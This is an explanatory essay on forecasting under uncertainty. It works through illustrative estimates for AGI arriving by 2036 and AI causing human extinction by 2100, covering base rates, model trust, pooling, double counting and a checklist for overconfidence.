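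If advisers report only a 4% chance of the disaster, the expected loss is $40 billion. That is less than the restriction would cost, so the government should leave the system alone.

Now suppose they add that a year-long study has a one in three chance of raising the estimate to 10% and a two in three chance of lowering it to 1%. Waiting for it would cost $5 billion, including the extra risk during that year. The government would impose the restriction only if the estimate rose to 10%, so the expected cost of waiting is 5 + 60/3 + 10 × 2/3, or about $32 billion. Waiting is now better than leaving the system alone. If the study could only move the estimate to 3.5% or 4.5%, neither result would change the decision and the $5 billion would be wasted.

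If the advisers report a range from 1% to 10% and refuse to weight the values within it, the choice depends on how the government handles ranges. A government that wants to limit its worst expected loss should restrict the system, because restricting costs $60 billion and leaving it alone could have an expected cost of up to $100 billion. A government that wants to limit its regret, meaning the difference between what it pays and what the best choice would have cost, should leave the system alone, because its regret could reach $40 billion that way and $50 billion if it restricts.

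Finally, suppose that planners work through the disaster as a scenario and think of a $10 billion emergency plan that would halve the damage. The table gives the expected cost of each option, in billions of dollars.

| Option | 1% chance | 4% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the system alone | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Restrict it now | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Adopt the emergency plan | 15 | 30 | 60 |

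If the chance of the disaster is 4%, the plan is the cheapest option, slightly better than waiting for the study. If the chance is anywhere between 1% and 10%, the plan costs at most $5 billion more than the best alternative. But the scenario alone couldn't have shown that the plan was worth $10 billion, because the plan is better than doing nothing only if the chance is above 2%.

The form of the forecast mattered here because the restriction is worthwhile only if the probability is above 6%, which is within the range of 1% to 10%. If the restriction cost $5 billion, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%. It would then be the best of the three options throughout the range, so the government could adopt it without deciding whether the chance was 1% or 10%.

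## Two worked forecasts: AGI within ten years, and extinction from AI

To judge whether a risk is above or below some threshold, a forecaster must combine base rates, models and other people's opinions into one figure. Two examples show how to do this for the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2036 and the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The inputs are all illustrative. Some come from published forecasts, and others, such as the chance that a model is sound, are invented. Readers can substitute their own and redo the arithmetic.

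### AGI by the end of 2036

The forecast uses LEAP's definition of AGI, a commercial system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work for a limited cost. This differs from the superhuman AI researcher that the AI Futures Project expects in 2027. A company could have such a researcher for its own use long before anyone could buy a system that also outperforms good lawyers and accountants.

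Laplace's rule gives a 12% chance of AGI within ten years if each year since 1956 counts as a trial, and 50% if each trial is a fixed amount of research and total research doubles by 2036. The average, about 30%, is a high base rate to start from, because the less optimistic priors gave 6% or less.

**Model.** Suppose a detailed model gives 85% and has a 60% chance of being sound. If it is unsound, the forecaster goes back to the base rate:

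0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 30% = 63%

Forecasters make similar reductions in practice. With Halstead's inputs, the AI Futures Project's August model gave nearly 90% for an Automated Coder by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered it to 80%, partly to allow for "unknown unknowns". If the fallback is 30%, that reduction amounts to about 83% trust in the model. The example uses 60% trust because AGI requires much more than coding, and because the model assigned a probability below 4% to the acceleration that METR's November report implied.

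The November surprise also shows that an unsound model may predict AI milestones too late. When an earlier model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, Lifland set his own median later, at 2030, and in August he was glad he had. By November his median for a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, was 2027. A forecaster who thinks the model's dates could easily be too late might use a fallback of 60% instead of 30%, which would raise the forecast from 63% to 75%.

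The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Together these imply a chance of roughly 20% by 2039. That is too high for this question, because 2039 is up to three years too late, and a lognormal curve through the panel's dates would give about 15% by the end of 2036. But the panel may also take some time to agree that AGI exists, so its members' probability for AGI itself could be higher, which would partly offset the first error.

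**Pooling.** The arithmetic mean of 63% and 20% is 41.5%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 39.5%. Both are about 40%, so the choice of mean hardly matters here.

#### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and uses the arithmetic mean.

| Input | Baseline | Lower answer | Higher answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 37%, if it is 5% | 46%, if it is 50% |
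| Model's estimate | 85% | 31%, if it is 50% | 45%, if it is 95% |
| Chance the model is sound | 60% | 33%, if it is 30% | 50%, if it is 90% |
| Panel's estimate | 20% | 37%, if it is 10% | 62%, if it is 60% |
| Weight on the panel | 50% | 29%, if it is 80% | 54%, if it is 20% |

The choice of panel and the weight it gets each move the answer by about 25 points, while the base rate moves it by only nine. The reason is clear once the steps are written as a single formula:

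answer = 0.5 × panel + 0.3 × model + 0.2 × base rate

A forecaster with these inputs should therefore spend less time refining the base rate and more time deciding whose opinions to include. The 60% in the panel row is a realistic alternative. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033 as of February 2026. Extrapolating from those forecasts gives roughly 60% by the end of 2036, though under a different definition of AGI.

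Changing one input at a time understates the total uncertainty. The forecast is 14% if the first four inputs all take their less favourable values and 75% if they all take their more favourable ones. Reaching 90% would require giving the panel no weight and being about 92% sure of a model that gives 95%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The panel and the model are not separate sources, because panel members read about the same trends and the same models. Averaging the two forecasts therefore counts the model partly twice. Suppose the panel reached 20% by giving the model's 85% a fifth of the weight and their other reasons the rest. If the formula gives the model a weight of 0.3, its total weight in the final answer is about 0.4. The panel's other reasons alone would imply a probability of just under 4%, so a forecaster who wants a view independent of the model should use that figure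 instead of 20%.

Nobody outside LEAP's panel can know how much weight its members gave to a particular model, but dates can show which evidence they couldn't have used. The members answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before METR's November report, so a model that includes the report adds new information to their forecast. The same model would add much less to a survey taken this December.

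Double counting causes larger errors when forecasters multiply odds. Suppose three people start at 30% and each moves to 63% after reading the same report, multiplying their odds by about four. Someone who mistakes their views for three independent pieces of evidence would apply that factor three times and reach 96%, when the one report supports only 63%.

This mistake is easy to make with the forecasts of November 2026. Lifland and colleagues call the METR report the biggest influence on their new dates, and Zvi describes Paul Christiano's new predictions as another prominent reaction to it. Mother Jones writes that the people giving the most alarming forecasts belong to a small world of nonprofits. If METR overestimated the acceleration, many of these forecasts will be too early for the same reason.

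Zvi also suspects that many people were reacting late to things they should have noticed months before. If so, the size of their revisions is a poor guide to the strength of the new evidence, and a forecaster who had already revised their forecast in the summer should revise it less now.

### Allowing for forecasts that were too slow

Past underestimates of AI support an earlier date, but only for part of the calculation. The experts' errors in the 2022 tournament averaged 0.75 standard deviations. After the same allowances for luck and shared causes as before, this suggests a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations.

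1. Apply the shift to the panel's 25%, which assumes that AGI arrives this century. It becomes 40%.
2. Multiply by the 80% chance that it does. The panel's figure rises from 20% to 32%.
3. Average this with the model's 63%. The answer rises from about 41% to 47%.

Also doubling the width of the panel's distribution would bring the answer to 49%. These figures are probably about as high as the record justifies, because the errors came from tests of well-defined tasks, while AGI as LEAP defines it must also be on sale and affordable.

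Correcting a known mistake is better than shifting the whole forecast. Todd found that he had misread benchmark trends by treating a rise from 2% to 4% more like one from 10% to 12%. On a steady logarithmic curve, it is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who has made this mistake should redo the extrapolation without the general shift. They also shouldn't apply the shift to the model's 85% if the model already includes the faster recent trend.

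A forecaster can decide now how to respond to later evidence. Suppose the forecaster thinks a model is 60% likely to be sound, and that the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 is 80% if it is sound and 30% if it isn't. If none appears by then, the probability that the model is sound falls to 30%, and the forecast for AGI by 2036 falls to 33% or lower. If one does appear, the probability that the model is sound rises to 80%, and the AGI forecast rises to at least 47%. A deliberate slowdown would make these updates unreliable, because it could delay the researcher even if the model is right about the technology.

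### Extinction from AI by 2100

Estimates of extinction risk often refer to different events. The 2022 tournament described in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. Carlsmith's argument is about existential catastrophe, which people could survive. The newest expert figures, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), are for AI killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years, and come from a LEAP survey in May and June.

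| Source | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas-Groff | Extinction | 2070 | 0.01% to 17% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Tournament's AI experts | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP's experts | Over 10% of people killed | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Averaging this column as it stands would mix extinction with events that are much easier to bring about. LEAP's figures need to be lowered first, because most disasters that kill a tenth of humanity would leave billions alive. The tournament's forecasts for all causes give a rough idea of how much to lower them. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the experts' medians were 20% for a catastrophe and 6% for extinction, a ratio of 30%. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%, a ratio of 11%.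 Multiplying LEAP's 2% and 10% by these ratios gives a chance of extinction from AI between 0.2% and 3%. The right ratio for AI could be higher, since an AI might pursue survivors.

Carlsmith's 5% also has to be multiplied by the share of existential catastrophes that kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows this share, so the next table shows results for 10%, 50% and 90%. The remaining steps are the same as in the AGI forecast, again with a 60% chance that the argument is sound. The table isn't adjusted for the difference between 2070 and 2100, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

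| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate from reference classes | 0.01% | 3.75% | 17% |
| Existential catastrophe, from the multi-step argument | 1% | 5% | 40% |
| Share of those catastrophes that cause extinction | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Extinction, from the argument | 0.1% | 2.5% | 36% |
| After allowing for an unsound argument | 0.06% | 3% | 28% |
| Tournament medians (superforecasters, average of both, AI experts) | 0.38% | 1.7% | 3% |
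| **Average of the last two rows** | **0.2%** | **2.3%** | **16%** |

The highest answer for extinction is about 70 times the lowest, while the AGI answers, which ran from 14% to 75%, differ by a factor of about five. None of the AGI inputs was very small, so none could change by a factor of hundreds. For extinction, the base rate alone varies by a factor of more than 1,600, and the argument's estimate by a factor of 360, because the uncertainty about catastrophe multiplies the uncertainty about how many people would survive it.

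Without the tournament medians, the range would be much wider, from 0.06% to 28%, a factor of more than 400. But the medians don't show where in the range the true probability lies. The two groups have been about equally accurate so far, which gives no reason to prefer either 3% or 0.38%.

#### The same argument with other people's numbers

The table may still understate the disagreement. Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable", and twelve reviewers of his argument arrived at totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with the middle two at 2% and 3.5%. The reviewer with the lowest total gave a 0.1% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones, and a 0.5% chance that the resulting damage would grow until humanity permanently lost power. Multiplying by two probabilities that small makes the total negligible whatever the other estimates are.

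In 2023 a group of superforecasters also gave probabilities for the six premises. Their combined answers were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%, but their combined answer for the whole argument was 1%. Part of the gap may come from pooling each premise before multiplying. If one person gives 50% to each of two premises and another gives 10% to each, their totals are 25% and 1%, which average 13%. Averaging each premise first gives 30% × 30%, or 9%. People who are worried about one premise are often worried about the next, and multiplying the averages ignores this. It is safer for each person to multiply their own numbers before pooling.

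#### How much the AGI forecast matters

Someone who raises their probability of AGI by 2036 should usually raise their estimate of extinction risk too, but perhaps not by much. LEAP's estimates of the risk that AI kills over 10% of people are 2% with slow progress to 2030 and 10% with rapid progress. If those were the only two possibilities, raising the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 50% would only about double the risk, from 2.8% to 6%.

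#### Claims the inputs can't support

The inputs don't justify putting the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. A forecaster who does so must think the superforecasters' 0.38% has less than a one in 3,800 chance of being right, and the experts' 3% less than a one in 30,000 chance. Including the lowest reference classes and the most sceptical reviewer's estimate doesn't make much difference, because averaging a tiny number with 0.38% still gives about 0.19%.

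They also can't support a claim that extinction is more likely than not. Even the high column reaches only 28%, and including the experts' median lowers it to 16%. Someone at 90% would have to give the experts' 3% at most a one in ten chance of being right, even if every other consideration made extinction certain. Astral Codex Ten once put the risk at 33%, slightly above the high column's 28%. A forecaster can reach that figure by giving an argument for high risk more weight than it has in the table, but should then explain what the tournament's forecasters missed.

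The middle column's 2.3% deserves little confidence either. Replacing the arithmetic mean of the reference classes with their geometric mean, 0.032%, would lower it to 1.6%, and no evidence shows that either mean is the right one to use. "Between 0.2% and 16%, with a middle estimate of around 2%" conveys the result better than a figure with a decimal place.

### A checklist for misplaced confidence

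Four signs suggest that a forecaster is more confident than the evidence justifies. They apply to low probabilities and late dates as well as high probabilities and early ones.

- The forecast starts from one reference class. Someone who cites only asteroids and other known threats, or only the animals that died out after humans arrived, should redo the calculation with the other class and publish both answers.
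- The forecaster makes no allowance for a wrong model. If the published probability is exactly what the model produced, the forecaster has treated the model as certain to be sound. The allowance should also include the chance that the model is wrong in the less expected direction, as the AI Futures Project's was in November.
- The range is narrower than the disagreement among informed people, and the forecaster gives no reason. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other each account for about half of the total variation. A forecaster with no special knowledge should therefore give a range about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's. Having tested an unreleased system could justify a narrower one, but feeling sure could not.
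- No observation would change the number. An AGI forecaster should be able to name a result due in the next two years and say how far it would move the forecast. For extinction the movement may be as small as the one point that participants in the adversarial collaboration expected, but a forecaster who can't name anything that would move the estimate even that far isn't basing it on evidence about AI.
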